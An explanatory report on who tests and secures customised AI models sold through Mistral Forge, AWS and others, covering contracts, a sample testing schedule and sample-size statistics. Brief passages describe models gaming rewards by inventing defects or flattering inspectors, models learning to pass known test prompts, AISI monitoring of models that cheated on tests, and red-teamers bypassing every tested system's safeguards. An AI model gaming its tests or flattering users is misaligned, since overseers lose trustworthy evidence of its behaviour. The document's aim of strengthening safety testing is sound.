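Customers can run Forge models on two AWS services, Bedrock and SageMaker. AWS announced the SageMaker option in February 2026, in *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models*. An earlier description by WorkOS, a software company, is therefore out of date in saying that Forge models run only on Bedrock. WorkOS also wrote in that description, from December 2025, that AWS did not provide the raw weights. According to current documentation, including AWS's *SageMaker Inference*, fully retrained models and models with an adapter merged into their weights go to SageMaker, while models with a separate adapter go to Bedrock. SageMaker offers custom Nova models in two American regions, using software packages that AWS supplies.

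Customers' access to the weights is less clear. If they train a model by reinforcement learning over several turns on machines that AWS manages entirely, they cannot download, export or directly view its weights, according to AWS's *Restricted Model Packages*. They can still use and evaluate the model inside AWS. For other training methods, the customer receives the storage address of the trained checkpoint. But to move such a model to Bedrock, the customer must keep it in storage that Amazon manages, according to AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*. These rules do not settle whether a customer could copy the files elsewhere. Still, both documented places to run a custom Nova model are AWS services, so it is safest to treat Forge models as hosted.

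A Forge customer may own its model and still depend on Amazon to run it, which narrows the product page's promise that "Every model you build stays yours". Amazon's plans can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reported that Amazon was deprecating most of the Nova line, including its high-end Premier model. Amazon kept Nova 2 Lite and Nova Forge, and continued to support the deprecated models for existing customers.

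A vendor can also run a model in the customer's building without handing it over. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. The customer provides the space and power, while AWS installs and operates the equipment. Amazon says that its operators have no access to the data while the model is answering, and that Anthropic has no access to customers' content. These are Anthropic's standard models, not customised ones, but the arrangement shows that a vendor can control the equipment that runs a model without seeing what the model does.

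### What Microsoft and OpenAI check

Microsoft checks for harmful content at two points in its fine-tuning service, according to its documentation from March 2025. Before training, it screens the customer's data for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer receives a list of the categories and pays nothing. After training, Microsoft tests the customised model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

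The second check, testing the finished model, is more important for most customers because training on harmless data can weaken refusals, and a screen for harmful data would not flag it. Testing could catch the damage, but plainly worded prompts can miss weaknesses, as they did in the medical Llama model that Chhabra and colleagues examined.

Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that it also checks both the training data and the finished model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user reports that a customised version of GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's safety evaluation, although a model trained earlier on the same data with the same settings had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another user objects that OpenAI rejected a clean training file as unsafe without explaining why. These are individual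 complaints, and some files that look clean to their owners may not be. But a customer who learns only that its model failed has little information to help fix it. Microsoft's list of categories is more useful, although it does not identify the offending examples.

OpenAI's checks will soon cover fewer models. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Existing users can start new training jobs for some months, and their customised models will remain available until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. After that, customers who still need a customised model will have to repeat the customisation and safety testing on a different base model.

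### When the customer holds the weights

None of these checks applies automatically when a customer trains a model on its own machines, where the vendor cannot see the training. In VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*, Elisa Salamanca of Mistral contrasts this private arrangement with those of competitors that require customers to upload their data and accept a "black box effect". She has a point, since customers of OpenAI's service cannot always find out why a check failed. But to get that privacy, Mistral's customers give up the vendor's automatic checks and have to replace them.

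Mistral may still see a good deal through its embedded scientists. Salamanca described work with financial firms that never expose their private programming languages to cloud services. Mistral helped one hedge fund write its own benchmarks, then trained a model to do better on them. Scientists who work this closely with a model are well placed to notice unsafe behaviour, at least while they are embedded with the customer. In this case the stated aim was a competitive edge, and a customer that also wanted safety testing would presumably have to ask for it.

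Amazon also released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and office tasks, on 1 December 2026 (*Introducing Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Customers can download the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, run Ergo on their own hardware and train it on their own data (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). They can also customise it on SageMaker with Amazon's training recipes. The abuse detection for Forge models runs inside SageMaker, so customers who run Ergo on their own hardware cannot count on similar detection unless they install their own.

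Google and NVIDIA provide software that customers can use to make their own models safer. Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* includes guidance on setting rules for a model's behaviour and training it to follow them, a tool for comparing models' answers, and classifiers for screening content. NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* combines software for post-training, evaluation and filtering. NVIDIA also lists security companies that have built on its tools, including Cisco, which uses automated red-teaming to look for a model's weaknesses. A capable customer could assemble much of what a hosting vendor provides and adapt it to its own risks. But neither Google nor NVIDIA would know if a less capable customer downloaded the tools and never configured them properly.

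These tools also need upkeep. NVIDIA stopped maintaining its safety package on 22 April 2026, about a year after launching it, and recommended separate products for scanning a model before release, filtering it in use and generating safe training data. A customer on an isolated network might keep using the old version for a long time. Hosting vendors can replace an outdated filter for all their customers at once.

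Salesforce's Missionforce Foundry, launched in December 2026, lets agencies train open-weight models inside their own networks. EconoTimes reports that it uses detailed permissions and records of where data came from, which help an agency audit what its AI agents have done. These features help investigate a failure, but they do not test a model's behavior before anyone uses it.

In a joint trial with an American science agency, Salesforce trained one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on satellite images for two hours. The model's accuracy at detecting wildfires rose from 26 to 88.4 per cent. EconoTimes reports no equivalent figures for safety, which may not matter much for a model that only looks for fires. The speed of the training matters more, because safety testing that takes weeks will not keep up with an agency that can change a model's behaviour in an afternoon.

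Foundry also involves another company. NVIDIA makes the underlying model, Salesforce supplies the platform, and the agency chooses the data and runs the finished model. NVIDIA knows most about the original safety training but is least involved with that finished version. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, has a similar arrangement. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reported in June that the company's new system lets American agencies deploy and control Nemotron models in their own environments.

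### Hosted and handed-over models compared

Holding the weights also protects customers from unwanted changes, because the model stays the same until they change it. Salamanca told VentureBeat about companies whose products broke when the vendor of a closed model released a wordier version. But any safety flaw the vendor discovers later also stays in the customer's model, unless the customer hears about the flaw and has the skill to fix it.

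The table shows what vendors can usually do, but a hosting vendor may promise not to use some of these abilities. AWS, for example, has promised not to read conversations.

| Ability | Hosted model | Handed-over model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | The vendor can run filters and make some of them compulsory. The customer can add more. | The customer chooses, installs and maintains the filters, and can remove them. |
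| Monitor use | The vendor can scan for misuse automatically. Whether its staff can read conversations depends on what it has promised. | Only the customer has the records. The vendor sees what the customer shares or what its embedded engineers notice. |
| Update the model or its safeguards | The vendor can change its filters for every customer at once. Retraining the customised model usually takes the customer's data and cooperation. | The vendor can offer a fix or a new version. The customer decides whether to install it, and may have to repeat its own training and tests. |
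| Withdraw the model | The vendor can suspend the customer's access or retire the model. | The customer can switch the model off. The vendor can end its support but has no technical means of recalling the weights. |

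## What the contracts say

A vendor that can filter, scan or retrain a customised model has to do so only if a contract or the law requires it. Mistral's published terms in force by mid-2026 covered legal roles, licence fees, data and stolen weights in some detail. They made the customer responsible for a model built on one of Mistral's, but did not assign the work of training that model to refuse harmful requests or of red-teaming it.

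### Who counts as the model's provider

The main clauses are in Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), which took effect on 28 November 2025. They set out who is the "provider", the party that carries most of a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. Mistral accepts that it is the provider of its own models. But if a product results from a change to one of those models "by or on behalf of Customer", or merely incorporates one, the product is the customer's and Mistral "shall not be considered as the Provider" of it.

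The words "on behalf of" can make a customer responsible for a model that Mistral's own staff trained. Suppose a ministry pays for embedded scientists, who choose the mixture of data, run the post-training on the ministry's computers and deliver the weights. They are Mistral's employees, but they are changing the model on the ministry's behalf, so the result is the ministry's product. The ministry then has the provider's duties, even though perhaps none of its own staff could repeat or check the work.

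A good argument for this arrangement is that the customer decides what the model is for and who uses it, and Mistral may never see it in use. The argument is weaker for the training itself, because the embedded scientists saw all of it and understood it better than the customer did.

The clause settles roles only between Mistral and its customer, and a regulator would apply the Act's definition of a provider. Each party must meet its own obligations under AI law, but if the law doesn't require red-teaming for a particular model, neither party has to do any.

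Mistral's definition doesn't fit a model pretrained from scratch well, since such a model arguably neither changes nor contains a Mistral product. Mistral may since have addressed this. *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that by 3 September 2026 Mistral had added a section headed "Additional responsibilities for Custom Models trained using a Mistral AI Training Product". The record omits the section's clauses, but ConductAtlas summarises them as specific obligations on customers who train custom models, which could include a duty to test. The section is worth reading before buying Forge, because it could change the division of work described here.

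In August, Mistral also changed its terms for other companies' models that customers access through its platform. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral offers those models "as is" and accepts no duties under AI law for them. A customer who builds on one would need to get safety information from the company that made it.

### Rules on use

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) bans many uses, including weapons development, warfare, running critical infrastructure and giving medical advice without proper qualifications. But the policy does not apply to Mistral's open models or to products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. So when Mistral hands a model over to a customer, the customer starts with few rules from Mistral about how to use it.

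This exclusion makes commercial sense, since an army or a power company could hardly use a model under the standard policy. But that policy would have been the obvious starting point for a refusal policy, and without it a customer would have to write its own, as HTX and Mistral did for Phoenix.

Mistral's Usage Policy excludes products that customers run on their own machines, but customers who run its audio-generating products this way still agree to follow the policy. The audio clause avoids most of the confusion by repeating the main prohibitions, including those on fraud and cloning a voice without consent. It also requires customers to label AI-generated audio where the law requires it. Mistral evidently considers voice cloning risky enough to restrict wherever the model runs, and it could restrict other dangerous abilities in the same way.

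Customers who buy through a cloud company or reseller face a similar inconsistency. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) forbid them from using its products in ways that violate "any of our policies", but the Usage Policy exempts partners' infrastructure. The exemption probably prevails because it is more specific, but a customer planning a sensitive use would be safer getting that confirmed in writing.

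### Audits and incident reports

Customers who run Mistral's products on their own machines must accept up to one audit a year, under terms that took effect on 25 March (Mistral AI, 2026). Mistral or its chosen auditor gives ten business days' notice and can then inspect documents, premises and computer systems. This right continues for a year after the contract ends. If the auditor finds unauthorised use, Mistral can charge the unpaid fees or order the customer to destroy the copies.

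Mistral's right to audit customers is evidently meant mainly to stop them using more than they have paid for. Customers with a usage limit must also report their usage every quarter, in units such as seats, pages or machines. An auditor could in theory also check compliance with the AI-law terms, which are part of the same agreement, but those terms set no standard for refusals or red-teaming, so an auditor couldn't judge the model on either. Customers get no matching right to inspect how Mistral trained the starting model.

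Mistral's best-known reporting rule requires customers to tell the company about a serious incident within 48 hours. The term comes from the AI Act and covers, for example, a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. ConductAtlas found the rule still in force in the version of the contract dated 25 September 2026. The full clause is narrower than ConductAtlas's summary, which suggests that the rule covers any serious incident. The clause's stated purpose is to let Mistral report incidents involving models it classifies as posing systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models.

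This clause seems likely to cover few customers at present. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page in its legal centre, classifies the base and instruction-following versions of that model as ordinary general-purpose models. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* does the same for versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5. A customer that started from Medium 3.1, as HTX did for Phoenix, would therefore have no duty under this clause to tell Mistral about a serious failure. It is also unclear whether the clause would cover a customised model built from a systemic-risk one, since the new model would be the customer's product.

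The customer must also cooperate with safety measures if Mistral asks, but this too applies only to models with systemic risk. The same part of the terms forbids customers from reporting a serious incident with a Mistral product to the authorities unless AI law requires it. Mistral may want to avoid duplicate or mistaken reports, but a public body should strike out this ban because it might want to warn a regulator before the law requires it to.

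Mistral is much stricter about leaks of its weights. A customer must report any suspected leak immediately, whatever the model's classification, and then take reasonable steps at its own expense to limit the damage to Mistral. By contrast, Mistral may never find out if a customised model recommends a fatal dose to a nurse.

### What Mistral must disclose

To plan safety training well, customers need to know what the starting model has already learned. Mistral promises to publish documentation on the abilities and limits of each model that falls under AI law, and to tell customers promptly about substantial changes to it. If Mistral discovered a new way around a model's refusals, this clause would presumably require it to tell customers only if the discovery led to such a change.

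If a customer asks, Mistral will also provide further information that the customer needs to understand the model's abilities and limits and to comply with AI law. It must normally answer within 14 days if the request is "sufficiently precise". Mistral will supply reasonable information for the required assessment if the customer's own product counts as a systemic-risk model, or if the customer has turned a Mistral system into one that the Act treats as high-risk.

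These promises are useful, but the customer has to know what to ask. It could ask which stages of safety training the checkpoint went through, how often it refused harmful requests in each of the customer's languages, and what Mistral removed from the pretraining data. Asking only whether the model is safe would probably be too vague. Mistral can still withhold trade secrets, and a vendor might well regard its safety-training method as one. The promises also cover only information, so a customer who learns that a checkpoint has had no refusal training still has to arrange that training.

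### Warranties, indemnities and limits on testing

Mistral sells its products "as is", as most AI companies do. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026), the contract limits each party's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Customers are solely responsible for what happens on their infrastructure and in their own products.

Mistral gives customers who buy through a partner only one warranty, which is that its products will match their documentation in all important respects when used under the terms. This offers little protection for a customised model, because the documentation describes the original model. Mistral does not promise to correct defects. The customer alone must judge whether the answers are accurate and suitable, and is solely responsible for the consequences if it switches off Mistral's output filters.

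An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs if a third party makes a claim. Mistral's indemnity covers claims that its products infringe intellectual property, such as copyright. In the partner terms, it excludes claims that arise from the customer's data, including training data, or from changes to the product by "any party other than us". A customer that retrains a model can therefore lose protection for claims that arise from those changes.

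Under that wording, when Mistral's embedded scientists run the training, AI law treats them as acting on the customer's behalf, so the model is the customer's. But the indemnity's exclusion for other parties' changes should not apply, because Mistral itself has changed the model. Joint projects such as Phoenix are harder, because the two sides might have to reconstruct who changed what. A good contract would settle this beforehand and use the same rule for both AI law and the indemnity.

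These indemnities do not cover unsafe behaviour. An indemnity against copyright claims would not help a customer whose customised model helped someone make a poison. A customer who buys through a partner must give Mistral a broader indemnity, which covers claims about any product the customer builds with the model.

The partner terms also make it harder to find unsafe behaviour. They ban bypassing a product's moderation and "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". On a plain reading, this could cover red-teaming, which involves trying to get past a model's safeguards. The liability cap does not apply to breaches of this section, so a customer that red-teamed its own model without permission could in theory owe more than it had paid. Mistral presumably wants to keep attackers away from its systems. It encourages Forge customers to evaluate their models and seems unlikely to sue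 over red-teaming. A cautious government lawyer might still stop the work, so the customer should get written permission.

Under the same terms, customers own the developments they make to customise a model, but Mistral keeps the underlying product. When the agreement ends, the customer has seven days to destroy every copy, including customised versions. The agreement ends automatically if Mistral's contract with the partner ends, so a ministry could have to delete its model because of a contract between two companies. This is hard to reconcile with Mistral's promise that customers own the result, although a customer who buys directly may get better terms.

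### How Amazon's and Microsoft's terms compare

Amazon takes on more of the copyright risk. As of 20 August 2026, AWS's list of services with an indemnity included Nova Forge models (ConductAtlas, 2026), so customising a Nova model does not by itself end the protection. However, according to another ConductAtlas record, AWS will not cover a claim about the model's output if the customer's own inputs or data infringed someone's rights. This exception probably applies to much of the risk from a customer's training data.

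Amazon's rules on how a model may be used also extend further than Mistral's. AWS applies its Acceptable Use Policy and Responsible AI Policy to Forge models on SageMaker.

AWS's service terms also include an example of a duty to test. Customers of AgentCore Payments, which lets AI agents pay for things, must "test, monitor, and implement safeguards", with human checks where appropriate. AWS wrote this duty for payments, where the possible loss is obvious. A similar clause for customised models would at least make clear that testing was the customer's job, though customers would still need to know which tests to run and what results were good enough.

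Microsoft sells models from several developers through Foundry, its platform for building with AI, and the terms depend on who made the model. For Mistral's models, Microsoft repeats the ban on security testing and the loss of indemnity after someone else changes the model. For Meta's Llama models, customers must indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to their use of the models and avoid activities that risk death or bodily harm, including military ones.

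Black Forest Labs, a company that makes image-generating models, has the strictest terms. Customers must either filter for unlawful or infringing content or review every image for it before distribution. They must also take reasonable steps to monitor abuse, indemnify the company against claims arising from their fine-tuning, and give up any claim against it over inadequate filtering. These terms come closest to assigning the safety work, and they give nearly all of it to the customer. But they cover the model's outputs and do not require anyone to test a customised version before release.

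### Standard terms and negotiated agreements

A ministry or a large bank is unlikely to buy Forge on standard terms alone. Mistral's terms for use on customers' own machines depend on a separate order form, and a major customer can negotiate changes. These agreements are mostly secret, so the HTX and DSO contracts may contain safety clauses that the standard terms lack. HTX and Mistral shared the safety work on Phoenix, so they presumably agreed on how to divide it.

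Standard terms still matter because they are usually the starting point for negotiation, and smaller customers may have to accept them unchanged. Some clauses that look unrelated to safety also affect it. ConductAtlas reports that payments under Mistral's commercial terms are non-refundable, so a customer whose model fails its safety tests has no obvious way to get its money back. Since 25 September 2026, for most kinds of update to those terms, a customer who disagrees with the change can only stop using the products before it takes effect. Previously, the customer could object and keep the old terms for up to 12 months. A ministry halfway through a training project can't easily stop, so its contract should keep the terms unchanged for the whole project.

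### A schedule for an imagined ministry

In a hypothetical case, a European health ministry wants a model for its drug inspectors, who work in two languages. It has decades of inspection reports, some of which describe toxic substances in detail. Mistral supplies a base checkpoint, and its embedded scientists help train the model on the ministry's computers. The ministry then runs the model on an isolated network. It also hires an independent testing firm.

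The contract could include a schedule that assigns each of the nine safety tasks to one party and states what counts as finishing it. The ministry would also name a safety lead, Mistral a training lead, and the testing firm a chief tester. The thresholds below are illustrative. The last column shows what Mistral's published terms, as of mid-2026, would leave unspecified.

| Task | Party in charge | Acceptance test | Under Mistral's standard terms |
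|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the starting checkpoint | The ministry, with Mistral's written advice | Mistral has disclosed each candidate's safety training and its test results in both languages | Mistral supplies some information on request, but nobody has to compare candidates |
| Filter the training data | The ministry, using classifiers that Mistral builds | A toxicologist reads 1,000 random documents and finds no more than two that the filter should have removed | The customer answers for its data, but nobody has to filter it for danger |
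| Decide what the model should refuse | The ministry | The safety lead has signed a policy with examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer | Unassigned when the model runs on the customer's machines |
| Train that behaviour | Mistral | The model meets the refusal targets on prompts Mistral has never seen | Unassigned |
| Test it | The testing firm | In each language, the model refuses at least 97 per cent of harmful requests and at most 5 per cent of similar harmless ones | The customer must judge whether answers suit its purpose, but nobody has to test before release |
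| Red-team it | The testing firm, with a toxicologist | After 20 person-days, no critical weakness remains open | Unassigned, and possibly forbidden without permission |
| Approve release | The ministry's safety lead | The exact version for release has passed every earlier test | Unassigned |
| Monitor it in use | The ministry | In a drill, staff find nine out of ten planted failures within a week | Mistral may scan models it hosts. Unassigned on the customer's machines |
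| Repair it | Mistral, using cases the ministry supplies | The failed cases now pass, and so does the full set of tests | Unassigned, and Mistral does not promise to correct defects |

The standard terms don't assign training, red-teaming, release or repair to anyone, wherever the model runs. If it runs on the customer's own machines, they don't assign the refusal policy or monitoring either. For each of the other three tasks, the terms create a related duty, such as supplying information or taking responsibility for data, but don't require the safety work itself.

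The refusal target of 97 per cent is close to the 97.6 per cent that Phoenix achieved on its local tests. It allows 15 failures among the 500 harmful requests in each language. A score of exactly 97 per cent would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, so a narrow pass is not strong evidence that the model meets the target. The chief tester should read the failures as well as count them, because one usable recipe for a poison would matter more than 15 mildly rude jokes.

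The testing firm should keep its prompts secret from Mistral, so that the model cannot simply learn to pass the test, as in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment. This risk is greater if Mistral gets its last payment only when the model passes, which the ministry would probably want because standard payments are non-refundable. The testing firm should get the same fee whatever it finds.

The safety lead needs the right to halt release without anyone else's agreement, and should not report to the official whose career depends on launching the model. A critical finding by the testing firm would halt release automatically. Only the ministry's most senior official could lift a halt, and would have to give written reasons. A halt would extend deadlines for as long as it lasted, so that neither side broke the contract by stopping. Mistral's scientists should be free to take concerns straight to the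 safety lead, because during training they may be the only people who can recognise a problem.

The contract would also have to override several standard terms. It should allow red-teaming of the customised model and the checkpoint it came from, and let the ministry report incidents to regulators. The 48-hour notice requirement should apply regardless of the model's classification and bind both parties, so that Mistral must also tell the ministry about flaws it finds in the starting model. If the agreement ends, the ministry needs more than seven days to replace the model.

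Retesting needs its own budget, or it will compete with new features for money. The testing firm's rate is a guess, with Mistral's fee for helping customers move their data elsewhere as a rough guide. ConductAtlas reports that fee as €180 an hour, or €1,440 for an eight-hour day. At €1,500 a day, 20 days of red-teaming and ten days of other tests would cost €45,000. Adding computing and reviewers who speak both languages might bring a full round to €60,000.

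In the first year, the ministry might need four full rounds of testing, costing €240,000 in total: one before release, one after each of two planned retrainings, and one in reserve for an emergency repair. Twelve smaller checks at €5,000 each, after changes to the model's instructions, tools or filters, would bring the total to €300,000. The contract should bar further retraining once that money runs out, because inspectors would otherwise be relying on an untested version.

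## Who is able to test a customised model

Money for testing helps only if someone can design the tests and judge the results. Mistral's embedded engineers build evaluations for customers, and *Mistral Debuts Forge to Bridge Enterprise AI Data Gap* describes this as a skill that many enterprises lack. In an interview summarised in ZenML's *Building and Deploying Enterprise-Grade LLMs*, Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, estimated that 90 per cent of companies could not make effective use of an open model checkpoint without significant help. Even technically sophisticated customers asked for Mistral engineers to spend half their time with them.

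Mistral sells that help, so the 90 per cent figure is best treated as a rough impression. Lample was also talking mainly about getting a model to run, which is a more common skill than testing one for dangerous behaviour.

DSO and HTX are well equipped, but they are technical agencies with research staff. A benefits office or a drug inspectorate probably employs nobody who has trained a language model and would struggle to tell a good test plan from a poor one.

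The testing tools are also immature. Whenever a team changes a model, it needs to rerun the old test cases to confirm that nothing has broken. Programmers have had good software for testing code this way for years, but Mistral's Timothée Lacroix said in The MAD Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley* (2026) that the equivalent for AI "isn't there yet". He said in the February interview, a month before Forge launched, that Mistral was building such tools.

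### Useful models and safe models

Customers are usually the best judges of whether a model is useful. Mistral customised a coding model for Ericsson to translate old code written around an internal language. Elisa Salamanca told VentureBeat that each engineer needs six months of onboarding for that work. An outsider could therefore hardly judge the translations. Mistral also trained a model to fill gaps in damaged manuscripts for a public institution, and only scholars who know the texts can tell whether a suggestion is plausible.

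Different safety tests measure different things and often need different people to run them. The table applies four kinds of test to the imagined health ministry, whose model helps drug inspectors. The last column shows what the ministry would learn from a benchmark made of ordinary inspection work.

| Kind of test | Question for the ministry's model | Who could design it | What a benchmark of inspection work would show |
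|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Does it find the defects that an experienced inspector would find? | Inspectors | Most of what the ministry needs to know |
| Refusals | Does it refuse to explain how to contaminate a medicine without detection, but still explain how to detect contamination? | Safety specialists and inspectors together | Very little, since inspectors' ordinary questions rarely call for a refusal |
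| Dangerous abilities | If its refusals failed, how much would it help a poisoner? | Toxicologists whom the ministry trusts with the answers | Nothing directly, and a high score could mean that the model knows more about poisons |
| Behaviour as an agent | With access to case files and email, does it stay within its instructions and admit its failures? | Engineers who can build a safe copy of the ministry's systems | Whether it finished the task, but usually not how |

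Testers can easily mistake a model's refusals for a lack of dangerous abilities. If a model declines every question about toxins, the test doesn't show what it knows about them. To measure that knowledge, testers have to get past the refusals or use a version of the model without them. A customer that started from an early checkpoint may already have such a version, because it can save a copy after teaching the model to follow instructions and before safety training. The customer would need to guard that copy carefully.

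Agents can fail in ways that tests of a single model do not reveal. Lacroix gave the example of one agent that can read privileged data and another that publishes material to the public. Each might pass its own tests, and the data would leak only once the two were connected. Mistral built a system for the shipping company CMA CGM that gathers evidence for port staff, who then decide when to release a container. A good test of that system would include the staff, because people who have seen a hundred correct recommendations may not look closely at the next one.

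Customisation can also remove abilities on purpose. Small models can't be good at everything, and Lacroix said at the Forge launch that customising them lets Mistral "pick what we emphasize and what we drop". A customer's benchmark measures what the team chose to emphasise, so unless someone tests the other abilities separately, users may be the first to notice a loss.

Customers don't have to write every safety test themselves. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. The test covers five languages, in text and speech, and would suit a customer that has given its model a new name and personality. But a public test can only cover risks that many organisations share, so the ministry would still need somebody to think of the contaminated medicine.

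### How many prompts are enough

Customers who have the right questions often ask too few of them. Suppose a model fails on a proportion *p* of harmful requests, and a tester tries *n* unrelated ones. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that fails on 1 per cent of requests has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of getting a perfect score on 300 prompts. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a perfect score on 300 prompts therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. For *n* prompts, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

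| Prompts with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 100,000 similar requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The last column applies only to requests like those in the test, so to interpret a failure rate the customer must estimate how often such requests will arise. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 uses will include about 100 harmful requests, and a failure rate of 1 per cent means roughly one failure. If the test was about giving inspectors correct doses, and every use involves a dose, the same rate could produce all 1,000 errors.

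Detecting a change takes more prompts than most people expect. Suppose the vendor's model fails on 1 per cent of harmful requests and the customised one on 3 per cent. The customer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of prompts needed for each model is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

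where *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.03. The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. The answer is about 765, and a slightly more careful formula gives about 770. At that size, the tester would expect roughly eight failures from the old model and 23 from the new one.

With only 300 prompts per model, the chance of detecting this threefold rise drops to about 40 per cent. The health ministry's plan to use 500 harmful requests in each language would give it about 60 per cent. To reach 80 per cent in both languages, it would need each model to answer around 1,540 prompts. Pooling the languages would save money, but the average could then hide a serious loss in one of them. Giving both models the same prompts is a better way to save money. It usually reduces the number needed, because the comparison then depends only on the prompts where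 their results differ.

These calculations assume that the prompts are unrelated. A tester under pressure may write 77 scenarios and have another model reword each one ten times. A model that fails on one wording will probably fail on several others. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between results for rewordings of the same scenario, those 770 prompts provide about as much information as 208 unrelated ones.

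The scoring also has to be accurate. AISI used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, and checked the monitor against examples found by hand. AISI still treated the counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases. If a customer's scoring program catches only 80 per cent of real failures, a clean result on 300 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.25 per cent, rather than 1 per cent.

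Averages are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Customers therefore need red-teaming as well as a large set of prompts. AISI's red-teamers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. As safeguards improved between generations of models, the time they needed to find a general method of bypassing the rules rose from minutes to several hours. The tested models were among the most capable in the world and came from companies with large safety teams. A customised model with weakened refusals may well take less time to bypass.

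Agent tests are harder to run in such numbers. Comparing two agents on 770 tasks each produces 1,540 records of their actions. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each record, reading them all takes more than six working weeks. Most customers will have to use another model to read most of the records, then check a sample by hand to see how much it misses.

### The embedded engineer's part

Customers without these skills can get them from the vendor for a fee. Mistral AI's *Services* describes a team of deployment strategists, engineers and applied scientists. According to The MAD Podcast, the scientists handle fine-tuning and continued pretraining, while the engineers adapt the system to the customer's organisation and decide which work to automate. *Services* includes evaluation and alignment in the offering but lists no tester or red-teamer among the roles.

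The embedded staff influence safety well before anyone tests the model. Mistral starts a project by agreeing on measures of success with the customer and checking whether the customer's data is ready. If the health ministry and Mistral agree only on accuracy and speed, any later safety work will slow the project without improving the agreed measures. Mistral also offers to make "the right trade-offs across latency, cost, reliability, and safety". The ministry ought to make the safety trade-offs itself, because inspectors and patients bear the consequences.

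Next, the scientist chooses the data mixture. An experienced scientist will know roughly how much general and safety data to add to the inspection reports. But the scientist may not notice that a dull-looking annex describes a practical way to adulterate a drug, and the inspectors may not know that including it in the mixture matters.

In reinforcement learning, the scientist also helps to decide what to reward. A model that earns points for every defect it reports may learn to report defects that don't exist, and one that earns points for inspectors' approval may learn to agree with them. These mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice when the score is rising. The best way to find them is to have an inspector read some of the highest-scoring answers, since training will encourage those answers.

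Using the same material for training and testing also causes problems. Mistral says in its launch post that customers can refine a model with feedback from their internal evaluations, and that software agents can generate synthetic data to "hill-climb evals", or raise test scores step by step. This is a normal way to improve a model, but Kutasov and colleagues found that once a team has trained towards a test, the score no longer shows how the model will handle new cases.

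Mistral's work on the hedge fund's benchmarks carried the same risk. The risk is less worrying for a trading model, because the market is a second test and a bad model soon loses money. A ministry may wait years for equally clear evidence that its model helps poisoners.

Even so, there are good reasons to let the vendor's staff do much of the testing. They know where similar models have failed, and they can ask the colleagues who trained the starting checkpoint. Outsiders have much less information. Mistral does not disclose its training datasets, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave it a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. An outside tester therefore can't check whether the questions in a public benchmark were already in the training data, which would inflate the model's score.

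The conflict of interest is still serious, because an embedded scientist who reports a major flaw delays a project that their employer wants to finish, bill for and advertise. Most scientists would probably report the flaw anyway. Honest oversights may be a more common problem. Someone who overlooked a risk when choosing the data is likely to overlook it again when writing the tests, and a second Mistral employee with the same training might too.

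A reasonable compromise is to let the vendor's staff write and run the tests that guide training, but not the secret release test. The embedded scientist should still give the outside testers a list of suspected weaknesses. If a customer can't afford an outside firm, a separate team at the vendor would be a better choice than the people who trained the model, although that team would also share the vendor's interest in a launch.

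### When the engineers leave

Mistral AI's *Custom model training* describes jointly built "centers of excellence" that are meant to give customers the expertise to continue on their own. It advertises more than ten jointly created AI labs and more than 100 custom models in production. Many customers probably have no such lab, but the figures don't show how many, because one lab can make several models.

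A customer that owns a model's weights may not know why the model turned out as it did. The weights don't show that the scientist who trained it tried a larger share of safety data and went back because the model became too cautious, or that one group of test questions had unreliable scores. Without that history, the next team may repeat the mistakes or remove a safeguard that looks pointless.

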